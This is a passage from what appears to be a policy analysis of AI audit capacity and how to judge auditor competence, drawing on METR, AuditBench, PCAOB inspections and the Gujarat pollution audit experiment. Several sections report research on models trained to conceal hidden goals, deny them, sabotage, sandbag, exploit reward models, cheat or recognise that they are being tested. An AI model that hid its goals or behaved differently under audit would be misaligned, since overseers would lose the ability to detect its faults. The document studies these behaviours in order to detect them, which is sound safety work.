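If the trend continues for another year, tasks at the horizon will take people about 270 hours, and repeating the exercise with three people on each of 20 tasks will take 16,200 hours. A 40% rise in effort looks low by comparison. But many tests need no timed comparison, and an auditor who has timed people on a set of tasks can reuse the results for each new model until the tasks become too easy.

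Suppose an auditor needs nine months to build a set of tasks and wants it to stay useful for six months after that. In those 15 months, models' time horizons would grow about 18-fold at the current rate. The auditor would have to start writing tasks that take a person nearly 500 hours, or three months of full-time work, while the best models' horizon is still 27 hours. It would also be hard to find people willing to be timed on tasks that long.

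### Tests that models have outgrown

GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, was hard for AI models in early 2024, but they had largely mastered it about a year later. Models outgrew METR's own tasks sooner. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By 8 May, a little over three months later, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

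The problem had started in February with Claude Opus 4.6. Its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, but Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could do nearly every task in the set, so it failed too rarely for METR to locate the point where its failures began. Nobody had timed people on some of the longest tasks, so METR also had to rely on guesses of how long those would take.

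The analyst's choices matter more when a test is nearly exhausted. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and older models' by less. ErnestScribbler's later reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), found that a plausible systematic error in the human task times would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. So the trend is good enough for planning staffing, but an auditor shouldn't let a release depend on whether a model's horizon is 20 hours or 30.

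Equal proportional increases in a model's time horizon don't always mean equal progress. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

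Opus 4.6 also reached the top of Anthropic's tests for automated research, according to the METR researcher's post, so the company instead asked 16 of its own researchers whether the model could replace an entry-level colleague, and they said no. The researcher predicts that if progress continues at the same rate, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities by mid-2027.

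An outgrown test still has some use, since a small or cheap model that fails it probably lacks the ability.

### What METR finds hard to measure

Time horizons work best for tasks whose answers a computer can check. Research also involves judgement, such as choosing which experiment is worth running, and METR has much less evidence about models' judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's reporting. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

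Models are getting better at designing evaluations, though. METR rates newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Those ratings fit poorly with the finding that no design was useful, which suggests that evaluation designs are hard to score. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

Real work may be harder for models than either kind of test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's horizons with internal data from OpenAI and Google on tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The METR-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam extrapolated these estimates from another index, so this isn't a direct comparison of two measurements. But OpenAI itself has reported that its models do worse on tasks set by its employees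 than on METR's original tasks.

Which figure to use depends on the risk being audited, so an auditor can't simply divide METR's figure by 33. An attacker can choose a tidy, checkable task, such as breaking into a particular computer, and the higher figure may be more accurate for such tasks. The lower figure is probably a better guide to whether a model could run a company's research unsupervised.

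### Ways to reduce the work

#### Screening before full tests

Screening lowers the average number of person-months per assessment. If a screening test takes s person-months, a full assessment takes f, and a share q of models go on to the full assessment, then

average effort = s + q × f

If screening takes half a person-month and a full assessment takes six, as estimated earlier, and a quarter of models go on to a full assessment, the average is two person-months per model. With these figures, screening saves labour unless more than 11 in 12 models go on to a full assessment, which becomes more likely as models become too capable for the screening test.

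A screening test may also clear a dangerous model, and the auditor won't find out unless someone assesses the model again. One way to check is to fully assess a random tenth of the models that pass. This raises the average work per model from two person-months to 2.45, which seems a small increase, though a body that clears only a few models a year would need several years to learn much from it.

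#### Reassessing only after a material change

This reduces the number of releases that count, but deciding what is material is hard. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed up to six months of improvements before a new assessment, and six months now brings much more change than it used to. By Cotra's account, time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. At one doubling every 3.6 months, they more than triple in six months.

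Small changes also add up. Eight updates that each improve a model by 10% will more than double its ability, even if no single update looks important. The auditor should therefore compare each release with the last fully assessed version, rather than with the version just before it.

#### Shared test suites

Sharing tests spreads the cost of building them. If six audit bodies split the 1,620 hours of human timing equally, each pays for 270 hours. Sharing is already common for simpler tests, and evaluation software such as Inspect and Moonshot comes with many public tests.

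The more people have the questions, the more likely some will end up in training data. Any mistake in a shared suite would also affect all six bodies, so if the tasks leave out one route to a cyberattack, they will all miss it. The bodies could share four-fifths of the tasks and each keep its own private fifth. A model that does much better on the shared part was probably trained on it.

One suggestion in the discussion under the METR researcher's post is to use unsolved research problems. Auditors wouldn't need to time humans on them, and the answers can't be in the training data. But once somebody publishes a solution, the problem is no longer a valid test for later models, so auditors would have to test all the current models at the same time.

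#### Reserve pools of accredited experts

A reserve pool adds people at the busiest times without changing the work. Suppose an audit body needs 40 people for ten months of the year and 80 for the other two. Employing 80 permanently costs 80 annual salaries. The body could instead employ 40 permanently and call in 40 reservists for two months, paying them a retainer of 10% of annual salary as well as their wages. That would cost about 51 annual salaries.

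Stein and colleagues recommend such pools on the basis of oversight in other industries, so there is little direct evidence that they work for AI. One danger is that several bodies will count on the same people. If three governments list the same 40 experts and all need them in the same seven weeks, each gets about 13. Reservists also need security clearances and some paid practice before an emergency. A pool can't handle steady growth, because when work more than doubles every year, the peak workload soon becomes the normal one.

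#### Continuous monitoring

Auditors who monitor a model's behaviour between audits save some effort on each assessment because they don't have to start again with every release. Monitoring can also make tests more reliable. In METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and found many cases of it cheating.

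At scale, false alarms can take more labour to check than monitoring saves. In the earlier example, 1,000 of 100 million daily conversations end with the model encouraging self-harm. A monitor that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless conversations would produce about 101,000 alarms a day, of which fewer than one in 100 would be real. Reading them at five minutes each would occupy more than 1,100 people. Auditors therefore have to use AI to sort the alarms, or read only a random sample. Monitoring public use also detects problems only after release, when the harm may already have happened.

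### Automated auditing

Automation could reduce the effort per assessment more than anything else, and it might keep doing so, because the progress that creates more work for auditors also gives them better tools. Running METR's tasks on one model should take about a day, but the whole evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, partly because things break and partly because people have to check whether the model cheated. At that rate, one team evaluating one model at a time would spend 24 to 48 weeks a year running this single kind of test on 24 releases. METR does not promise to measure every model, and its page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models it had not measured.

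#### What the auditing agents found

In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described three AI agents that each do part of an auditor's job. Anthropic tested them on models that its researchers had deliberately given strange goals or habits.

- The investigator looked for a model's hidden goal. It succeeded in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when it could combine the findings of several runs.
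- The evaluation agent wrote tests for a given behaviour, and 88% of them measured what they were supposed to.
- The red-teaming agent held hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel and found seven of ten planted behaviours.

A difference in tasks may explain why METR found no AI-designed evaluation useful, despite the 88%. Anthropic told its agent which behaviour to test for, while METR wanted new ideas for evaluations that its researchers would find worthwhile. If so, auditors can already hand over much of the test writing to AI but should still decide what to test.

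In a larger trial, reported in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or being secretly loyal to a country, and to deny it. An investigator agent then questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

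| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus records of standard automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus a tool that tries to make the model more honest by changing its internal activity | 22.3% |
| Conversation, plus a second AI that writes varied text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

Sheshadri and colleagues found that giving the agent more tools sometimes made it perform worse. It might neglect a tool, fail to separate useful evidence from noise, or draw the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. White-box tools helped on some easier models but did worse overall than the best black-box tools. This is surprising because tools for reading a model's internals were key to finding the hidden goal in Anthropic's 2025 work. Auditors may still need white-box access, since a human expert might use the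 same tools better.

The averages also hide large differences between models. With the best tool, the agent succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions. The tool gave almost no advantage on models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. An auditor won't know which of these kinds a real model resembles, if either.

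Using two different methods is probably better than using the same one twice, because repeating a weak method won't necessarily help. Using conversation alone, the agent detected a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but excessive deference to users in only 17. With records of test conversations, it detected the deference in 41 runs and the concern for animal welfare in 37. If the two methods fail independently, using both would detect the deference 74% of the time and the concern for animal welfare 97% of the time.

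The trial used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the investigator. Today's best models would probably do better in that role, but they would also be harder to audit. Each run produced ten guesses, so even a successful run usually left at least nine wrong answers for a person to rule out.

Human auditors and automated agents may do best together. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a human auditor working with an automated agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and cleared both harmless ones. But the sabotaging models had not been trained to hide what they were doing, and three out of three is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 37%. Models may also behave differently when tested.

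#### Guidance on automated evaluation

The main international guidance is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, the UK and the US. It covers existing tests that software can mark, often using another AI. It recommends comparing the automated marks with human ones on a representative sample, and suggests using automation as a screening tool "alongside periodic human review".

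This is sound advice for a small part of an audit. The guidance excludes tests of safeguards, AI agents and models' tendencies to misbehave, as well as expert assessments and studies of whether a model helps people do harm. It also doesn't cover how to build a test or interpret the results, so a new auditor who followed all of it would still have most of the difficult work to do.

The human check matters most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in 2% of its answers. A marker that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless answers will flag 6.7% of all answers, more than three times the true rate. The auditor can correct for this only after measuring both kinds of error.

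The guidance also warns that automation can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily. Auditors with too little time will be strongly tempted to work this way, and could easily neglect emotional dependence, which is harder to score automatically.

### How late would an understaffed auditor notice?

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, modelled how the amount of testing affects the delay before anyone notices a danger. They put danger on a scale from 0 to 10, with a threshold at 5, and let it rise by one unit per time step. A test can only reveal a level of danger that the model has reached. If tests detect danger at a constant rate k, the chance that testers still haven't noticed when the model is x units past the threshold is

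e^(−kx)

and the average delay, if testing continues for long enough, is 1/k steps.

Bova and colleagues compared two rates, one four times the other, and found an expected delay of 0.5 steps at the higher rate and 1.5 at the lower. (Rates of 2 and 0.5 reproduce these results.) The delays differ only threefold because the average leaves out cases where testers never notice, which happened just under 10% of the time at the lower rate.

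The results get much worse if nobody builds tests for higher levels of danger. When the detection rate fell to 0.1 for level 6 and above, the chance of missing the crossing altogether rose to about 10% for the well-resourced testers and 40% for the others. But if testers put all their effort into tests above the threshold, they get no warning as the danger approaches. Bova and colleagues advise dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current level and tests for more severe dangers.

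The model can also quantify the effect of falling coverage. Suppose the detection rate starts at 2 and falls in proportion as auditors complete a smaller share of the work.

| Coverage | Detection rate | Average delay | Chance of not having noticed after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 0.5 steps | 14% |
| 53% | 1.07 | 0.9 steps | 34% |
| 28% | 0.57 | 1.8 steps | 57% |

If one step were one doubling of the time horizon, the average delay would grow from less than two months to more than six. Nobody knows whether danger rises at that pace. The model's numbers are only illustrations, and it has only one scale of danger and no false alarms. The more useful result is qualitative. When auditors do half the work, they leave half the dangers unchecked and also find the rest later.

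A body that delays building its tests has to catch up by doing the same work in less time, and with less information about how fast the danger has been rising. Noticing the danger isn't enough, because a company near a deadline may dismiss an early warning as a false alarm, as Bova and colleagues point out.

### Should releases wait for the auditors?

Suppose the remedies work fairly well, so that a third of releases need no reassessment, screening halves the average effort on the rest, and shared suites and automation save a fifth of the remaining work. Together these cut the work by 73%. In the opening example, coverage after two years would be 107% instead of 28%, but a year later it would fall to 57%. One-off savings of this size delay the shortfall by about two years, unless auditing agents keep improving fast enough to offset the growth in work.

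The alternative is to let audit capacity set the pace:

releases allowed = staff-months available ÷ (capabilities assessed × person-months per assessment)

If auditors could fully cover 24 releases now, they could cover about 19 after one year and 15 after two, even with 40% more staff each year. Developers would want to release 36 models after one year and 54 after two.

#### For and against

The advantage is that no model would reach the public before someone had assessed it. Developers would also have a strong reason to give auditors money, computing power and access, because a shortage of auditors would delay their products. At present, a shortage mostly does them no harm. The METR researcher argues that people need to decide what to do when AI develops faster than anyone can easily measure it. Models have already outgrown some of METR's tasks, which suggests this is partly the case now.

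But a limit on the number of releases would delay harmless updates, including ones that fix security flaws or make a model safer. A government that wanted to block AI could easily do so by underfunding the auditors. The limit would also pressure auditors to approve models quickly, and developers in other countries could carry on as before. The EU's experience with medical devices suggests that politicians would extend the deadline once the queue became embarrassing.

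Limiting releases could also reduce safety. If a developer may release only two models a year, each will probably be a bigger jump in capability. Bova and colleagues warn that testers who see fewer steps learn less about how danger rises with capability and are more likely to be surprised. They suggest that a government that expects new models to approach a threshold unnoticed consider mandatory incremental scaling instead, with smaller steps and more time for testing.

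#### Pacing capability instead of releases

A better rule would limit how much more capable a new model can be than the developer's last fully assessed one. Minor updates could be released after screening, while a much stronger model would have to wait for a full audit. If each doubling of the time horizon required a full audit, each developer would need about 3.3 a year at the current rate, and six developers would need 20. At the earlier median of 180 person-months per audit, that would take 300 full-time staff. That is still more than AISI and its American counterpart have, but the number would no longer grow whenever a company released another cheap version of the same model.

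The time horizon alone would be a poor trigger, because a model can get better at biology or at keeping lonely people talking without getting much better at software. Auditors would need a trigger for each danger, and people could dispute how each one is measured, as they can with other measurements. The rule would also have to cover models that companies use only internally, as Amodei's proposals for pacing the frontier would. Otherwise a developer could keep building on an unassessed model for months before releasing it publicly.

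An auditing system also needs a rule for late audits. If the unfinished audit concerns whether a model can help with weapons, the developer should have to wait, because a mistake could kill thousands of people and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. For less severe dangers, it seems more reasonable to limit the wait to perhaps two months, after which the developer could release the model with a public notice listing the unfinished assessments. The government could also count these notices to see how many audits it had failed to staff.

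## Checking whether auditors are competent

If an auditor reports no serious problems, the model may be safe or the auditor may not have known how to look, and the report could be identical in both cases. Counting unfinished audits would not show whether the finished ones were any good either.

Suppose that one model in ten has a serious hidden problem. If an auditor finds a share d of such problems, never raises false alarms and reports nothing wrong, the chance that the model has a problem anyway is

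P(problem | clean report) = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

where p is the share of models with a problem, here 0.1. For a strong auditor who finds 90% of problems, the answer is about 1%. For a weak one who finds 30%, it is about 7%, not much better than the 10% before anybody looked.

It takes many audits for a track record to distinguish a strong auditor from a weak one. Over 20 audits, the strong auditor has a 15% chance of finding nothing, and the weak one has a 54% chance. The developer may also replace a model before its hidden problem causes any harm, so nobody learns that the auditor missed it.

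Clients mostly judge auditors by reputation. Shea Brown, who runs the AI audit firm BABL AI, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that clients have "no way of telling externally" whether a firm can do the work. Someone with an impressive LinkedIn profile may never have done an audit.

Even a capable auditor can produce a misleadingly clean report if the model detects that it is being tested. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, scored how hard it was to tell automated audit conversations from real use. The average score rose from 4.6% to 32.8% when they gave the auditing agent real instructions, tools and code. The added realism made no significant difference to how often the models cheated, which is mildly reassuring, but even the improved audits were usually distinguishable from real use.

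### Four checks and what they miss

| Check | What the checker does | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting files | Reads the auditor's records and asks whether they support the conclusion | Missing evidence, arithmetic errors, overconfident conclusions | Problems that left no trace in the records |
| Repeating the work | Has a second auditor run some of the tests again | Carelessness and invented results | A flaw in a method that both auditors use |
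| Measuring agreement | Gives several auditors the same evidence and compares their judgements | Conclusions that depend on who happened to do the audit | Mistakes that all the auditors make |
| Planting a problem | Gives the auditor a model with a known fault | Inability to find that kind of fault | Inability to find other kinds |

The stray dollar sign in the Beam tests shows how these differ. An inspector who read the raw answers could have spotted it. A second auditor who ran the same software would have got the same wrong score, and several auditors who saw only the scores would have agreed on the wrong conclusion.

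Reading an audit file also takes much less work than repeating the whole audit. An inspector might need a few weeks to read the file, while a second auditor would need another 180 person-months to repeat the audit, based on the median given earlier.

### Inspecting files: the accounting model

American accounting has the best-known system of file inspections. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the collapse of Enron. The board inspects firms with at least 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms at least every three years, and publishes the results.

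Inspectors pick some of an audit firm's audits, mostly the riskier ones, and check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. They don't redo the accounts. If the evidence was insufficient, they record a "Part I.A" deficiency. The audited company's accounts may still be correct, just as METR could agree with Anthropic about the risk from its models while rejecting much of the support for that view.

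The table shows the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency, as reported by Ho and Flook (2026) in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| These four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
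| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

Across all the firms the PCAOB inspected, the share of examined audits in which auditors had too little evidence rose from 29% in 2020 to 40% in 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement*. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) reports 46% for 2023 and 39% for 2024, more than 20 years after the board was created. Inspectors look for audits likely to have problems, so these audits are not typical, but auditors evidently still fall short fairly often in a profession that is much older than AI auditing and has settled rules.

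Small differences between firms' inspection results mean little. The board inspected 64 audits at each of the four largest firms and found three deficient at Deloitte and eight at KPMG. If those had been random samples, the true rates could be anywhere from 1% to 13% at Deloitte and from 6% to 23% at KPMG. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents auditors, rightly cautions in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that inspection findings aren't a comprehensive assessment of a firm.

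#### Better auditors or softer inspectors?

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) estimates that the fall from 20% to 8% at the four largest firms had about a 1 in 14,000 chance of happening by luck. If earlier trends had continued, the rate would have been 14% to 17%.

EY attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The post's author suspects that the inspectors have become more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the board, had replaced all but one of the board's members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. The four reports were also dated over a span of nine weeks, whereas the previous year's all had the same date, possibly because some firms persuaded the board to remove findings. The author admits that this is speculation, because the process is confidential.

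Outsiders therefore have the same difficulty judging the inspectors as judging the auditors, because a low deficiency rate may mean good audits or weak inspections. Adding another layer of inspectors would raise the same problem again, so at some point someone has to compare an auditor's findings with answers already known to be correct.

#### An equivalent for AI

Brundage and colleagues modelled their proposed non-profit "auditor of auditors" on the PCAOB. They also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund published studies of how good audits and auditors are. These studies could start before any law creates the non-profit.

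*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more detailed design. An oversight body would inspect a mixture of randomly chosen audits, high-stakes audits and audits that had drawn credible complaints. It would accept each one, accept it with corrections or declare it materially deficient. An auditor whose conclusion was unsupported would have to redo the analysis at its own expense, and one with serious or repeated failures couldn't get new work until the body had reviewed its status. Approval would cover particular kinds of audit, so a firm approved to assess AI tutors couldn't automatically assess cyberattacks. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI and might one day need this body's approval.

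Inspections would be weaker for AI audits than for accounting audits, partly because AI auditors often agree the criteria with each client, whereas accounting inspectors can compare a file with detailed published standards. Someone inspecting an AI audit could check whether the evidence supports the conclusion, but would find it harder to show that the auditor should have run a different test.

The other is the small number of audits. If an AI auditor completes six full audits in a year and inspectors find no deficiencies, its true deficiency rate could still be as high as 39%. An AI board should therefore read every important file instead of a sample, and shouldn't publish percentages that look as precise as the accounting ones.

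Kalkar and colleagues also say the oversight body shouldn't carry out evaluations, to avoid conflicts of interest. That would rule out AISI, which would otherwise be a natural choice because it has the expertise. A separate board might have to borrow experts for a few weeks at a time.

The PCAOB's recent history shows the risk of political control. Companies fund it through compulsory fees, but these did not protect it from cuts because the SEC oversees its budget. Government approval would give an AI board legitimacy, but a hostile government could weaken the board in the same way. Fixed terms for board members and a budget set several years ahead would reduce this risk.

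### Repeating the work: the Gujarat experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions. On paper, these auditors were competent and closely regulated. Each four-person team needed degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and had to renew its certificate every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certificates for filing false reports.

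In practice, a plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300. Taking the measurements usually cost more than that, so some auditors presumably did not take them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a reform. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly chose about half for a new system with four parts:

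- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, compared with the 24,000 or so that other plants reported paying.
- Technicians from engineering colleges returned unannounced to measure a random 20% of the readings again, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

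They calculated the error for each pollutant as

error = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) ÷ standard deviation of the repeat readings

and averaged the errors across pollutants. Towards the end of the second year, technicians also took repeat readings at some plants under the old system, so that Duflo and colleagues could compare the two.

#### What changed

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. The reform cut false reports of compliance by 80%, to about 6% of readings.

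Plants in the new system also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the result held when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings under the two. The auditors knew how to measure pollution and did so when they had a reason to, so lack of skill was not the main problem. More training or stricter degree requirements would have done little. Anyone who checks whether an AI auditor is competent should also ask whether the auditor has a reason to use those skills.

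The experiment tested the four parts together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. A plant can still bribe the auditor if the regulator only raises the fee, and can still choose a lenient auditor if the regulator only adds repeat measurements. The researchers do have some non-experimental evidence that linking pay to accuracy improved reporting further.

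#### Which parts would work for AI?

| Part of the reform | Could governments copy it for AI? |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | Yes, where several qualified auditors have no conflict of interest. In a field with only one or two, there is little to randomise |
| Fixed fee from a central fund | Yes, if the fee covers specialists and computing power as well as ordinary staff time |
| Unannounced repeat measurements | For tests that are cheap to run again |
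| Pay linked to accuracy | Only where the repeat measurement is a trustworthy guide to the truth |

The reform relied on being able to repeat auditors' measurements cheaply. A technician could sample the same chimney or drain a few days later, with the same equipment, and get a reading to compare with the auditor's. Some AI tests can be repeated in a similar way. A second auditor could put the virology questions to Beam again in a day or so, or mark a random sample of answers. They could also repeat a check of whether a company's monitors catch planted misbehaviour, though this would take longer.

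Repeating a six-month study of emotional dependence, however, would cost as much as the original. A checker could still reanalyse the raw data, which would expose statistical errors but not a badly chosen group of users. There is no agreed instrument for measuring hidden misalignment.

Linking auditors' pay to accuracy could do harm when nobody knows the truth, because accuracy would then be judged by agreement with the second auditor. An auditor who tried an unusual test and found something alarming might lose money for it. Governments should limit accuracy bonuses to repeatable measurements and pay a flat fee for other work.

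Repeating a fifth of the audit work would be expensive but possible. It would add 36 person-months to the 180 needed for each model. For 24 models a year, that means 72 more full-time staff, on top of the 360 doing the audits themselves. A cheaper rule would be to repeat a fifth of the automated tests and reanalyse the data from one human study per audit.

The plants reduced their pollution because they expected the regulator to act on honest readings. The regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity. The White House accord has no legal penalties, so more honest audits under it might not change developers' behaviour as much.

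AI models may recognise when they are being tested, and auditors in Gujarat also faced a version of this problem. Plants knew when the auditor would visit and could turn on their pollution controls for the day. The unannounced repeat visits made this harder. An AI auditor can't surprise a model in quite the same way, but could compare the model's behaviour in tests with records of its ordinary use.

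### Do auditors agree with one another?

Competent auditors who examine the same evidence separately should usually reach similar conclusions. In principle, a public body could easily test this by giving three teams the same confidential file, forbidding them to confer, and comparing their answers.

The raw percentage of agreement is misleading when most answers are the same. Suppose two auditors each judge 100 safety claims and each accept 90. They agree on 88 of the 100, which sounds impressive. But each rejected ten claims, and they have only four of those in common. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

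κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two people who each accepted 90% of claims at random would agree 82% of the time, so kappa here is (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or about 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Nobody seems to have published such a test of human AI auditors. The closest evidence comes from AuditBench, in which Sheshadri and colleagues ran the same AI investigator 16 times on a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation. With one tool for reading the model's internals, the investigator found the bias in eight of the 16 runs. Two runs picked at random would therefore reach the same result only about half the time, and whether a single report mentioned the bias would depend on luck.

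When the investigator could only talk to the model, it found the bias in one run out of 16. With some other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15 runs, which is what reliable auditing would look like. The talk-only runs agreed with one another far more often than they found the bias, but nearly always on the wrong answer. Gujarat's auditors were also consistent under the old system, repeatedly reporting readings just below the limit.

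When auditors disagree, at least one of them is probably wrong, but agreement is only weak evidence that they are right, especially if they all think alike. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that evaluators and AI companies' staff share so many friends and ideas that the field could become a "monoculture". A test of agreement should therefore include people from different backgrounds, such as a security specialist who has never worked with an AI company.

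### Planting a problem

#### The 2025 auditing game

Only the planted-problem test compares an auditor's answer with one the examiner already knows to be true. Anthropic ran the best-known example in 2025. Developers often train a model using a second program, called a reward model, that scores its answers. Reward models have flaws, and Anthropic's researchers trained a model to exploit them. For instance, the model added chocolate to recipes that shouldn't contain it, because it had learned that the reward model gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. The researchers also trained it to conceal this objective.

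Four teams then had three days to investigate the model without knowing the objective. Three teams could study the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth had only black-box access and did not find it.

This result is better evidence about access than about skill. The least successful team also had the least access, so nobody can tell whether its members were worse auditors. Four teams are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If they were a random sample of auditors, three successes would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. To compare skill, an examiner would have to give every team the same access and more than one model to audit.

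#### Later versions

An auditing game with human players is hard to repeat, because people who know the answer can't play again. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) released a copy of the game's model so that other researchers could test their methods on it. The copy is useful for developing tools, but it can't serve as an exam because any candidate can look up what is wrong with it.

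In another 2025 game, by Taylor and colleagues, some models deliberately underperformed on tests, and auditors who could only question the models failed to identify them. Treutlein and colleagues sensibly included harmless models in their sabotage test, because an auditor who calls every model dangerous would catch every saboteur.

AuditBench used an AI investigator in place of human players and tested it on 56 models. The investigator could start afresh each time, which allowed 896 runs for every set of tools, far more than any examiner could ask of people. The results also showed that an auditor's score can more than double depending on how the examiner sets up the test. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22% on the hardest, and the types differed only in how the researchers had planted and concealed the behaviours.

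#### What a good result can't show

An auditor who passes has shown they can find one kind of planted fault. They may know nothing about viruses or company governance. Natural faults may also be harder to find, because researchers plant faults with narrow extra training that can leave recognisable traces inside the model. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of AuditBench. They also point out that the original model already had quirks, so an investigator could find a real problem and get no credit because it wasn't the planted one.

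People who know they are taking a test may also work harder than usual. To avoid this, some forensic laboratories hide test cases among their routine work, so analysts don't know which cases are tests. Kalkar and colleagues suggest doing the same with AI evaluators where feasible.

A public body could test an auditor by slipping 20 invented incidents into the thousands of monitoring records the auditor reviews, then counting how many the auditor reports. This would be easier than passing off a doctored model as a company's next release. The developer would have to cooperate, and someone would have to remove the invented incidents before the auditor published anything.

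#### A better exam

The exam would need more than one faulty model. Suppose an examiner wants to separate auditors who find 90% of faults from those who find 60%. If the exam had ten faulty models and auditors had to identify at least eight to pass, 93% of the stronger auditors would pass and 17% of the weaker ones. The examiner could use ten clean models to measure how often each auditor raises a false alarm.

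At three days each, 20 models would take a team up to 12 working weeks, which is too long for a yearly exam. An examiner could give candidates one day per model instead, or spread the test over several years. Exams for the investigators' AI tools can be much longer, since repetition doesn't tire software, but each new version would need a new exam.

### Standards that leave skill undefined

The full title of AEF-1, the 2025 standard for outside evaluations mentioned earlier, is "Minimum operating conditions for independent third party AI evaluations". According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind the standard, include METR, RAND, Transluce and SecureBio, and the European AI Office has endorsed the standard's key provisions.

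The standard requires evaluators to stand aside if they or their immediate family hold shares in the company under evaluation, and to have enough access to answer the question they are investigating. These requirements are sensible, and many past evaluations would have failed them. But meeting them doesn't show that an evaluator is competent, since someone with no shares, full access and plenty of time could still write a test that measures the wrong thing.

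No other institution has filled this gap. Kalkar and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that there were no criteria or institutions for certifying AI evaluators. Personal certificates and ISO/IEC 42006 cover auditing management systems, which is a different skill from evaluating AI.

Legislators have started to use the word "competent" without saying who decides what it means. An Illinois law from July 2026 will require large developers to have independent audits every year from 2028. The auditors must be competent and financially independent, but the law doesn't name a body to approve them. California passed a law in September that lets organisations apply to the state for recognition as verifiers, based on their expertise, independence and documented methods. Another new California law will require AI auditors to register by 2029, which will let the public see who the auditors are but not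 how good they are.

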